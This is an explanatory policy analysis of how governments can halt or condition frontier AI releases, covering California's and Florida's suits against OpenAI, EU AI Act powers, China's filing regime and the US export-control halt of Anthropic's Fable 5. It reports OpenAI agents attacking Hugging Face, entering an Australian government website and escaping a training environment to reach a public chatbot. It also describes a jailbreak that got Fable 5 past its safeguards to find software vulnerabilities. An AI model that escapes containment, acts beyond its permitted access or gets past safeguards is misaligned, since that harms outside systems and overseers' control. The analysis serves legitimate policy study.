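Breaking a promise in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework would not automatically breach SB 53's duty to follow a framework, because OpenAI covers its legal duties in a separate Frontier Governance Framework. Under the Unfair Competition Law, the state can rely on any public statement likely to deceive people, and it does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive them.

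In its public nuisance claim, the state argues that unsafe testing threatens everyone who uses a computer connected to the internet, and that the possible harm outweighs the social value of testing this way. The claim does not depend on a promise, so if a court accepts it, the same argument could be used against a developer whose framework promises almost nothing. But nuisance law is vague and can be slow. Santa Clara County sued lead paint makers in 2000, other Californian cities and counties joined the suit, and the companies settled for $305 million in 2019.

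Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to end the alleged practices, remove the danger to the public, return improperly obtained money and give up any profits from the violations. He also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation of the Unfair Competition Law. If the court found that two defendants each committed one violation in each of 80 incidents, the penalty would be $400,000 (80 × 2 × $2,500), less than the maximum for a single violation of SB 53.

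The total could be far larger if the court counted each misleading message separately. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic implants. The trial judge had set the penalty at only $1,250 per violation but counted hundreds of thousands of violations.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the suit appeared to "single out OpenAI" over a problem every major AI laboratory had identified. He said the company had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and worked constructively with the attorney general. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), OpenAI had earlier called the attack a "warning shot" and promised more isolated test environments and faster intervention.

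If other laboratories have the same problem, OpenAI may find it easier to argue that its precautions were normal for the industry, but that would not address the claim that it misled the public about those precautions. Bonta was still defending the suit in his newsletter the following Sunday. No court had ruled on the allegations when International Business Times UK reported on them.

Other states are also pressuring OpenAI. A coalition of attorneys general has demanded information about the July attack, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. At least eight states were already suing the company over harm they say its chatbot, ChatGPT, has done to users.

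If California wins, a judge could impose conditions on how OpenAI tests its models, much as a regulator attaches conditions to a licence, but they would bind only OpenAI. The state has to prove its case first, and OpenAI can keep developing models in the meantime unless a judge orders otherwise. California also has a financial interest in the industry's growth. The Los Angeles Times reports that the state attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and that this helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus.

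### Whether auditors can replace a regulator's refusal

An outside auditor could find breaches that the attorney general would otherwise never hear about. Stanford Law School's *AI Life Cycle Core Principles Framework Scoring Analysis* (2025) shows that the August 2025 draft of SB 53 still required independent audits. Lawmakers removed that requirement before passing the bill.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, does not require audits either, but it is somewhat stricter than SB 53 in other respects. Developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee the developers. The maximum fine for a repeated violation is $3 million, which a company with annual revenue of $65 billion takes in about every 24 minutes.

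Illinois's SB 315 provides for audits from 2028. An early version of California's SB 813, a bill on state-designated auditors, offered developers that passed an audit some protection in injury lawsuits. The 2025 text of AB 1405, another California bill, requires auditors to register with a state agency and lets the public report misconduct.

Auditors are easier to introduce than a new regulator. They can be paid more than civil servants, and several firms could develop different methods. But an auditor who only checks whether a developer followed its framework will pass a developer that followed a weak one. To do a regulator's job, the auditor would need a standard for judging whether the framework was good enough.

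It also matters who chooses and pays the auditor. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested this in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories hired their own pollution auditors. These auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was above it. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and checked a sample of their readings. Auditors working under the new rules were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory had met the limit, and the factories cut their pollution. Measuring smoke is simpler than judging whether an AI model could escape human control, so someone auditing an AI company could even more easily skew the findings to please the client.

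An auditor can block a release only if the law requires the auditor's approval, as a California committee briefly proposed for SB 1047. European medical device law requires such approval for many devices, which manufacturers cannot sell without a certificate from a private firm called a notified body. But certifiers do not always catch fraud. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone for years while a German firm, TÜV Rheinland, certified its quality system. The manufacturer knew when inspectors were coming and hid the evidence.

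Auditors could do part of a regulator's work if the state assigned them to developers, checked their results and barred the release of models without their approval. This would be a system of prior permission in which private firms make the first decision. Under a law that requires only a yearly report, a developer can release a model before the auditor has examined it.

### Federal attempts to override state laws

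In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that included a ten-year ban on states enforcing most AI laws. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove the ban. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The Standard reports that Bonta has warned against giving Congress exclusive authority over AI because Congress has failed to agree on rules for data protection or AI in the past.

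Congress has not passed an equivalent safety law to replace the state ones. This weakens the argument, made by supporters of a single federal law, that developers should not have to follow 50 sets of rules for a product they sell nationwide. SB 53 already allows for a federal law. The state law does not apply where federal law overrides it, and California can let developers follow federal incident-reporting rules instead of its own if the federal rules are at least as strict. A developer that chooses this option and then breaks the federal rules still violates SB 53.

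Companies have challenged state disclosure laws too. Elon Musk's company xAI has sued over AB 2013, arguing among other things that forced disclosure would take its trade secrets in violation of the US Constitution. A developer could make a similar argument against SB 53, but that argument would be weaker because SB 53 lets developers redact trade secrets.

The claims against OpenAI might survive even if a federal ban on state AI laws ended SB 53. The House's 2025 proposal made an exception for general laws that treat AI like any other technology, and California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance apply to every kind of business. A ban with a similar exception would still let the attorney general sue over misleading safety promises, but developers would no longer have to publish the frameworks that contain those promises.

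## The European Union and China: withdrawal powers and prior registration

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to tell a developer to withdraw an AI model from the European market. Neither California nor New York has given itself that power over frontier models. But developers do not need the Commission's approval before they release a model. China requires companies to get a form of permission before they open a chatbot to the public, though its tests mostly concern forbidden content.

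### What developers send to Brussels

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on general-purpose models "with systemic risk", meaning roughly the most capable ones. It presumes a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The European Commission's *Article 52* requires the developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. The developer can argue that its model is an exception but must prove it. The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative, and the developer must then wait six months before asking it to reconsider.

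A developer can carry on training without waiting for a reply to its notification, so the notification is not an application. Article 55 of the act, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)*, requires developers of these models to test them and to assess and mitigate systemic risks, including risks that arise during development. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattack.

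Most developers meet these duties by following a voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the EU published in July 2025. The signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Meta declined to sign that summer. According to activeMind.legal's *Article 55*, a developer that follows neither an approved code nor a European standard must show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means. The act does not require the developer to wait for the Commission's verdict.

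The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part of the code that covers severe risks. A signatory writes a safety framework that divides each main risk into measurable tiers, including at least one that its model has not reached. It estimates when the model will reach the next tier and describes the safeguards it would then need. It may go ahead with a model only if it judges the risks acceptable, with a margin for error. The framework must also describe any influence governments have on that decision, so a company can comply by stating that they have none.

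The code's deadlines leave officials little time to object. A developer has to settle its framework at least two weeks before it puts the model on the market, and then has five business days to give an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these models. The Office may therefore have the framework for only five business days before release. The model report, which contains the test results and the company's reasons for going ahead, is due by the day of release. If the Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company can send an interim version with its reasons and deliver the full report up to 15 business days later. The model can then be on sale for three weeks before the Office sees all the test results.

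The Office does not have to approve the notification, the framework or the report. The EU's approach falls between requiring developers to publish a plan and requiring them to hold a licence, because developers file their plans with a regulator that can intervene.

Even so, the AI Office learns much more than California does. Signatories send it at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and normally update the reports on their most capable models every six months. They must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that their model was involved, even if nobody was hurt. The attack on Hugging Face would probably have counted as such a breach, but OpenAI might not have had to report it under SB 53.

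The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have these duties. They warned that hundreds of models could pass the 10^25 threshold within a few years, and wanted the Office's AI safety unit to grow to 100 staff.

### From a question to a recall

The Commission can start by using Article 91 of the EU AI Act to demand a developer's documentation and any other information it needs to check compliance. It must state the legal basis, the purpose, the deadline and the possible fines. The developer can answer through lawyers but remains responsible if the answer is incomplete or misleading.

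If the answers are not enough to judge compliance, the AI Office can test the model itself after consulting a board of national representatives. The European Commission's *Article 92* also allows the Office to investigate a model's systemic risks without suspecting a breach of the law, particularly after an alert from the act's scientific panel of independent experts.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), a set of procedural rules, lets the Commission demand unusually deep access, including the source code, the weights and every level of access that the company's own employees have. The Commission can also have the company switch off logs that would record what the testers do. It chooses any outside experts and considers their business ties with the developer over at least the previous year, and the developer can object that an expert is not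 independent. The Commission can fine a developer that refuses access, whereas METR could assess Anthropic's models only on terms that Anthropic accepted.

After that, the Commission can request measures under *Article 93* "where necessary and appropriate". It can ask a developer to reduce a systemic risk if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about that risk. It can also ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and the article sets no further condition for doing so. A developer would probably argue in court that a recall needs at least as much evidence as a demand for better safeguards. The Commission is also free not to act, unlike authorities that have a duty to prohibit under Article 19 of Seveso III.

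Before requesting a measure, the AI Office can hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make that offer binding and close the matter. The American nuclear regulator uses confirmatory action letters for a similar purpose.

The procedural rules let the Commission order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. It can do so only if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the act protects, and it has made a prima facie finding that the developer has broken the act. This is the closest European law comes to a power to block a frontier model's release.

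No court has tested the Commission's power to order interim measures. The Commission created that power in its own rules, which it adopted under articles of the AI Act that let it set out arrangements for evaluations and safeguards for fining procedures. A developer could argue that a ban on selling a model goes beyond what those articles allow. If the argument succeeded, the Commission would have to rely on Article 93 instead.

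### What a refusal would cost

Article 93 lets the Commission "request" a withdrawal, and the main penalty for refusing is a fine. Article 101 caps the fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. To impose a fine, the Commission must find that the developer intentionally or negligently broke the act, refused information or access, or ignored a requested measure.

For a company with yearly revenue of $65 billion, a 3% fine would be $1.95 billion, or about eleven days of revenue. That is 1,950 times the maximum for one violation of SB 53. But the Commission bases the fine on revenue from the previous financial year. If the company's revenue had tripled to $65 billion in a year, the maximum would be about $650 million, or less than four days of current revenue.

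If 20% of the $65 billion comes from the EU, a fine of $1.95 billion equals 55 days of European sales. A company that expected a withdrawal to last longer might find it cheaper to refuse and pay the fine. However, the Commission could presumably fine it again, and few large companies would want to defy a regulator openly. A British offshore operator that ignored a prohibition notice would be committing a crime, which is a clearer deterrent.

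Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam, quoted in Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), expects more corrective orders than large fines in the first year. He thinks ordering a company to stop using a system until it proves compliance could hurt more than a fine.

Before fining a developer, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes. The developer can see the documents that the findings cite, and its outside lawyers and technical experts can normally see almost everything else in the file. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. A Commission decision stays in force during a court challenge unless a judge suspends it.

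The rules set no deadline for the Commission to finish a case. In July 2026 it fined Google €890 million under another EU law, the Digital Markets Act, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). It had opened its first investigations of Google under that law in March 2024. A contested AI case could easily take as long, and by then the developer would probably have replaced the model. The Commission has five years from the end of an offence to impose a fine, and each investigative step restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years. Such long periods suit punishment better than prevention, and an interim order is the only one of these powers designed to work quickly.

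### The Commission's first formal requests

The AI Office spent the year before August 2026 in informal talks with developers about compliance. The European Commission still calls such talks its "first tool of choice" and uses its formal powers when talks are not enough.

The European Commission sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as the 24th, and Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as the 29th. One set covered security, outside evaluations and how developers monitor models after release. The Commission did not name the recipients, but they included developers of some of the world's most advanced models. Mondaq reports that another set went to more than 30 companies that had published no detailed summary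 of their training data and had not joined the informal talks. The documents were titled "Simple request for information", although a developer that ignores a request under Article 91 can be fined.

On 11 September, when asked about the incidents with OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters that developers should "get their house in order" and that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, considers it new for the Commission to mention a recall in connection with actual incidents. etailment reports that the Commission is also building secure facilities to test advanced models itself.

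In October the Commission was still reviewing the replies, including some from Chinese companies. Arab 48 stressed that a request does not mean a company has broken the law. By the start of December 2026, the requests were the only formal step the Commission was publicly known to have taken against model developers.

A recall would not have prevented the July attack, because OpenAI was still testing the models and had not put them on the market. The European Commission's *General FAQ* extends the act to some internal use, such as running a model for processes essential to a service for customers. The duty to reduce risks from development also applies before a recall is possible. But to enforce that duty for an unreleased model, the Commission would have to know that the model existed and what it could do.

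### How China tests a chatbot before launch

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect on 15 August 2023. They require a security assessment and a filing for services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes almost any chatbot open to the public. They do not apply to models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public in mainland China.

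On paper this is weaker than a licence, because the measures refer to an older filing procedure for algorithms, under which a company files within ten working days after launch. In practice the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, expects companies offering their own large models to complete a separate filing first. Baidu unveiled its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 but did not open it to everyone until 31 August, after receiving approval.

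The company tests its own model, or hires someone to do so, and submits a report to the CAC's provincial office. Officials there review the report and try the model themselves before passing the application to the national office. A company that builds an app on somebody else's filed model usually needs only a simpler local registration.

A technical document from February 2024 set out the tests, and a national standard that replaced it in November 2025 kept the same general approach. The 2024 document lists 31 risks, including inciting subversion, promoting ethnic hatred, discrimination, infringing copyright or privacy, and giving unreliable answers in fields such as medicine. The company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering these risks. It tests the model on at least 1,000 of them, drawn at random, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable.

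In a separate test, the model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should not answer. It may refuse no more than 5% of a set of harmless questions, some of which concern China's political system and history. This limit keeps companies from passing with a model that avoids every sensitive subject. The company must also check its training data and reject any source in which more than 5% of the material is illegal or harmful.

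A model can give 100 unacceptable answers to 1,000 questions and still pass the tests. A regulator can tolerate that rate for offensive remarks, since it can have them deleted later, but the same rate would make little sense for instructions on spreading a disease, where one good answer might be enough. The 2024 document urges developers to watch for models that can deceive people, copy themselves, or help with malware or biological and chemical weapons, but it sets no test or pass mark for these dangers. A Chinese government-backed framework from September 2025 discusses weapons and loss of control at more length, but companies do not have to follow it.

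The CAC had registered 302 generative AI services by the end of 2024, 238 of them that year, and more than 600 by November 2025. The CAC publishes successful applications but not refusals. Companies that are refused often receive comments and apply again. An employee of an AI company in Hangzhou told the Financial Times in 2024 that his firm had failed the first time for unclear reasons and needed months to pass.

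The measures also let officials order corrections after launch and, in serious cases or if the company refuses, suspend the service. In the first phase of a campaign that began in April 2025, the CAC took action against more than 3,500 AI products, some of them for operating without the required filing. App stores help enforce the rules. Apple removed more than 100 chatbot apps from its Chinese store shortly before the measures took effect, telling developers that they needed a permit.

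### What China's experience says about prior permission

China's system weakens the claim that prior permission for AI services is unworkable. Officials have processed hundreds of applications. The months-long wait burdens applicants, particularly small firms, but Chinese companies have still built some of the world's best models with downloadable weights.

If the drafters' estimate of five to 15 developers is right, the AI Office would have far fewer applicants than the CAC. But it would have to decide whether a model could help someone make a weapon or could escape its developer's control, and a bank of 2,000 questions cannot settle that. The Chinese figures show that a state can make companies wait for a decision, but they provide almost no evidence on whether officials can judge severe risks well enough to decide correctly.

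China also has advantages that a democracy would not want to copy. The CAC does not have to publish reasons for holding up an application, and a company has little prospect of overturning its decision in court. A company could challenge a European refusal in court, as Hornbeck challenged the American drilling moratorium, so the Commission would need written criteria and evidence it could defend. The model reports and evaluations under the AI Act could supply some of that evidence, but at present the Commission may receive the full report only after the model is on sale.

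## Halts without a licensing law: export controls and court injunctions

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used its power over exports to make Anthropic withdraw its two newest models, although no American law requires a developer to get permission before releasing a model. In September Florida asked a state judge to stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside approval. A government that is alarmed enough can improvise a halt, but the company may not learn what standard it failed or what it must do to resume.

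### From a voluntary review to a compulsory halt

On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026), an interview with American lawyers, explains that the order gave federal agencies 60 days to set up a classified benchmarking process and a voluntary framework for reviewing models. The benchmarking would decide which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models", and the framework would give the government access to those models for 30 days before their wider release. The White House nearly issued the order in May with a 90-day window, but pulled it over worries about American competitiveness. Under the final version, a developer can decline the review, and one that takes part does not need the government's approval to release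 its model.

The agencies had 60 days, until 1 August, to prepare the threshold and the framework. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June, more than seven weeks before that deadline.

The two products share one underlying model. Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went only to a few trusted partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive cybersecurity. Fable 5 was for the general public, and its classifiers blocked requests that might help a hacker. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute, private testers and Anthropic's own staff together spent thousands of hours before the launch trying to get past these safeguards. None found a universal jailbreak, a single technique that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. American officials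 had therefore examined the safeguards before release, but they did not have to approve or reject the release.

Researchers at Amazon then found a way to prompt Fable 5 into identifying several software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Amazon reportedly took its concerns to the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, whose department does not oversee AI testing. According to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, an official told Axios that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release.

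At 5.21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. It required the company to get permission before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use either model inside or outside the United States. The order took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time. It switched off both models for everybody and left its older ones running.

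### The law behind the letter

The government did not publish the letter, its reasons or its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) concludes that the basis was most likely the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department's main authority over civilian technology that also has military uses. The act lets the department privately tell a company, in what lawyers call an "is informed" letter, that it needs an export licence for an activity that may involve the development of weapons of mass destruction. Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to American makers of chips and chipmaking equipment, usually about particular Chinese customers, and often follows them with public restrictions.

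Giving a foreign national access to controlled technology inside the United States can count as a "deemed export", so the letter could apply to foreign engineers working in California. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the letter as the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model on national security grounds. This type of letter was familiar, but Just Security found its breadth unprecedented because it covered every foreign national in the world instead of a few named buyers.

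The Commerce Department was thus using a licensing law that fit the case poorly, because it was designed to control who receives a technology, not to judge whether a product is safe. If Just Security has identified the right statute, Commerce had to connect a trick for finding software flaws with weapons of mass destruction, and in June it did not publicly explain the connection. The letter also left Americans free to use Fable 5, including any who wanted to commit crimes with it. Everyone lost access only because Anthropic could not tell which users were American. A developer that checked passports could have kept its American customers, who would still have been able to use the bypass.

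Transformer argues that the administration knew this and used export controls because it wanted the model off the market for Americans too. That is plausible, but it means the order's reach depended on how Anthropic signed up its customers.

Wilfully breaching American export controls is a crime, and an individual can go to prison for up to 20 years. A developer might weigh a European fine against lost sales, but few executives would weigh a prison sentence that way. Anthropic complied the same evening but said it disagreed.

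### How the models came back

Anthropic spent the next two weeks going through the Amazon report with the government and Amazon. It trained a new classifier that, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. On 26 June the government cleared Mythos 5 for more than 100 American organisations and agencies. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users on 1 July, 19 days after the letter. Anthropic announced that access to Mythos 5 was also restored, but according to Slaughter and May's interview, restrictions remained for organisations outside the United States.

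Anthropic takes in about $3.4 billion in 19 days at the revenue rate it reportedly reached by the end of July. Its revenue in June was probably lower, and customers could switch to its older models. But if the suspension cost it only 1% of that sum, it lost $34 million, which is 34 times the maximum fine for one violation of California's SB 53.

Anthropic made commitments as well as providing a new classifier. Ghaffary and Eastland's *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* describes a letter of 30 June in which the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, recorded the company's pledge to "proactively deter and address security risks" and its agreement to work with the government on protocols and standards for future models. Anthropic's own list of commitments is more specific. For models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, it promised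 to give designated officials early access to the model and its safeguards, and to have its engineers help test both. It also promised to tell the government about significant jailbreaks and to provide computing power for official tests.

Anthropic was already doing some of this, and it has long favoured government testing. But it made these promises while the government was keeping its newest products off the market, so they were hardly voluntary. Anthropic also had no equivalent of the restart checklist that the NRC draws up for a closed reactor. The official who spoke to Axios said that the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems, perhaps in a few weeks. Anthropic could do nothing to meet that condition. It eventually satisfied the government with a classifier and a set of promises.

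### Was the halt justified?

According to Gold in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, the government believed that the bypass gave Fable 5 the abilities of Mythos. If it did, anyone with an account could have used a model that, by Anthropic's description, finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Officials who had just heard this from a large technology company had reason to order a halt before investigating, because a successful attack on a bank or a power grid may be irreversible, unlike a pause of a few weeks.

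Anthropic disputed the facts, saying it had at first received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. In later tests, it found that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, even its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one demonstration of an attack. On this evidence, attackers could get the same help from other models without the bypass.

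Anthropic ran these tests on its own product, which it badly wanted back on sale. Anthropic also said that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, had tried both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If this is accurate, the department's own specialists thought highly of the protections that the department had treated as inadequate.

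On the public evidence, Anthropic has the stronger technical argument. Its strongest point is that a halt on Fable 5 does little good if an attacker can use a rival's model for the same purpose. Anthropic had compared Fable 5 with GPT-5.5 by the evening of the letter. Officials could have asked for such a comparison before acting, or within days of acting, but no rule required them to.

The company agreed that the government should be able to "block unsafe deployments", but through a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear and based on technical facts. It wrote that the June order met none of these conditions. It also warned that applying the same standard across the industry would essentially halt new releases, since no developer can yet make a model that resists every jailbreak. Anthropic has proposed scoring jailbreaks by how much ability they add, how many tasks they work for,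 how easily someone can turn them into an attack, and how hard they are to discover. A regulator could adapt this scale into a published test for a halt, though it would want to set the scores itself.

Transformer, which also says dangerous models probably need government oversight, called the result the worst version of a licensing regime because it was arbitrary and came after release. Earlier in the year, the Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after contract negotiations failed, and Anthropic was suing over the label. Nothing public establishes that this dispute led to the export letter. But the government had published no criteria or reasons, so it could not dispel the suspicion by pointing to anything that would have led it to treat another company the same way.

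### OpenAI holds back GPT-5.6

On 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the company would limit its next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to a preview for selected partners at the government's request. The administration approved the partners. OpenAI said it did not believe "this kind of government access process should become the long-term default".

No order against OpenAI is publicly known. Ghaffary and Eastland say the company acted under pressure from the administration, and they connect its decision with the treatment of Anthropic. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had reportedly refused a request to pause and then lost both its models in one evening. Braithwaite's enforcement pyramid predicts that firms yield to informal pressure more readily when the threat of harsher sanctions is credible.

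But the pyramid depends on companies knowing what will happen if they resist, and OpenAI had to guess. A request also leaves nothing for a court to review, and an outsider cannot tell whether officials chose the approved partners because they were safe or because they were well connected. OpenAI accepted a delay that no published rule required. Another developer might have refused, betting that the government would not act.

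### Florida asks a judge to stop OpenAI

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and Altman on 1 June, accusing them of hiding ChatGPT's dangers, particularly to children. On 28 September he asked the circuit court in Highlands County for a temporary injunction, which would apply until the case ends. Tom's Hardware's *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI* lists the claims behind the request as deceptive and unfair trade practices, negligence, defective design, failure to warn, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance.

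In the motion, Uthmeier first asks that OpenAI stop developing AI models without independent third-party guardrails and approval. He also wants the company to stop offering ChatGPT to minors in Florida, collecting data from children under 13 without proper safeguards, and describing the product as safe or accurate. He further asks that ChatGPT stop speaking in the first person and prolonging conversations to keep people engaged.

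Much of the motion's evidence comes from OpenAI. According to WPTV's *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT* (2026), the motion describes the attack on Hugging Face and other incidents involving the company's agents. One agent allegedly got into an Australian government website in June. OpenAI learned of it in August and told the Australian authorities on 10 September, through a routine inbox for reporting security flaws. The motion also quotes Paul Christiano, a new member of OpenAI's board, who wrote that he did not think the company was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level, and Altman, who told the UN Security Council that companies should not train models unless they can make an extremely strong case that humans will keep control of them.

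*Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) reports that the motion describes OpenAI leaders' calls for government limits as asking the government to "tie them to the mast". This is effective rhetoric, but believing that the whole industry needs rules is not an admission of breaking Florida's consumer law. If courts treat candid warnings as confessions, company lawyers will advise executives to give fewer warnings.

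#### A lighter burden for the state

A party that wants a temporary injunction normally has to show that it will suffer irreparable harm without one. Uthmeier argues that he only has to show that he is substantially likely to win the case, because Florida's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act expressly lets the state seek injunctions. If the judge agrees, Florida can get a halt without first proving how dangerous OpenAI's next model would be.

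The argument supports some of his requests better than others. A law against deception is an obvious basis for ordering a company to stop making misleading claims, but a less obvious one for stopping research on a model the company has not yet advertised. To stop that research, Florida probably has to show that the development itself is an unfair practice or a public nuisance, which is a newer and more difficult claim.

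The other weakness is the order's territorial reach. The provision that the motion cites makes an injunction "effective throughout the state", and OpenAI is based in San Francisco. A Florida judge can clearly regulate how the company sells ChatGPT to Floridians, but Tom's Hardware doubts that the order would apply outside the state, and a ban on development that applied only in Florida would change little. Florida could reply that OpenAI does business there and that a judge may give orders to a company before the court, but OpenAI would certainly contest an order covering its work in California.

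OpenAI had tried to move the suit to federal court, but Judge Aileen Cannon sent it back to state court in September. Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026) reports that she found no basis for federal jurisdiction and held that complete preemption did not apply. Under that doctrine, some federal laws displace state law so thoroughly that a state claim counts as a federal one. Her decision settled only which court hears the case, so OpenAI can still argue in state court that federal law overrides parts of Florida's claim.

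#### A pause that OpenAI controls

Three days before Florida filed the motion, OpenAI had reported that it had paused all training of its most capable models, along with testing and any use of them with software tools. An agent had escaped its training environment and reached a public chatbot. Responding to the motion, OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the company would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards in place". According to WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI*, he added that OpenAI wanted to work with states on policies for "the entire AI industry — not just one company".

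The pause gave OpenAI a good argument that the court faced no emergency. But the company chose when to stop, and it will choose when its safeguards are good enough to start again. Florida wants a third party to decide when they are good enough. The judge would then have to settle who that third party is, who pays it, what it must test and what result would be sufficient. A nuclear or offshore regulator has staff and published guidance for such questions, while a county court would have to work out the answers from the arguments of two opposing legal teams.

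In November the motion was still pending, according to court records cited in Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. By then others were asking for similar orders. Nonprofits including Public Citizen had sued all five companies in San Francisco under California's law on unfair business practices, seeking to stop them from developing their most advanced models any further. Eight states that sued OpenAI in October want a ban on self-improving models unless the company can ensure that the models are aligned with human values. California, in its suit over the Hugging Face attack, seeks changes to OpenAI's testing.

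If several of these suits succeed, OpenAI could face different conditions from different judges, while a developer that has not been sued would face none. This gives some support to Pusateri's complaint about singling out one company. The complaint is also an argument for a general law, but until Congress or a state passes one, an attorney general's main tool is a lawsuit against a particular company.

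### The White House accord

On 29 September, the day after Florida filed its motion, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". NDTV Profit, in *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026), names the companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The accord provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. The Associated Press reported that Trump would name someone to oversee it. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

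An outside auditor who reports to the board could still be useful, particularly at a company with weak controls. But the accord gives nobody outside the company the power to refuse a release, and a company that breaks it loses only some goodwill in Washington, though that goodwill may be valuable. Companies had good reason to sign after watching Commerce remove Anthropic's models in June, so the accord's influence may come more from the unpublished export letter than from its own text.

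### Compared with a licence

The table compares these measures with the parts of a licensing system that protect the public when the regulator is reluctant to act and protect the company when the regulator acts arbitrarily.

| Part of a licence | Export letter to Anthropic | Florida's requested injunction | Executive order and accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria known in advance | None published | General laws on deception, negligence and nuisance | The order's threshold is classified |
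| Evidence | Partly verbal at first, and not public | Filed in court, where OpenAI can contest it | Tests and audits that companies agree to |
| Reasons | No specific details in the letter | The state's arguments are public, and the judge would have to rule on them | None, since neither measure includes a power to refuse |
| Appeal | Very limited | To a higher state court | Nothing to appeal against |
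| Conditions for resuming | Negotiated in private | Approval by a third party | The company decides |

The export letter falls furthest short on the right to appeal. The Export Control Reform Act exempts Commerce's decisions under it from the general statute on judicial review of federal agencies, which Hornbeck used to challenge the 2010 drilling moratorium. Anthropic could have argued that the letter violated the Constitution or went beyond the act altogether, but it could not have brought the ordinary complaint that the decision was arbitrary. It negotiated instead and got its models back before most lawsuits would have reached a first hearing on the merits.

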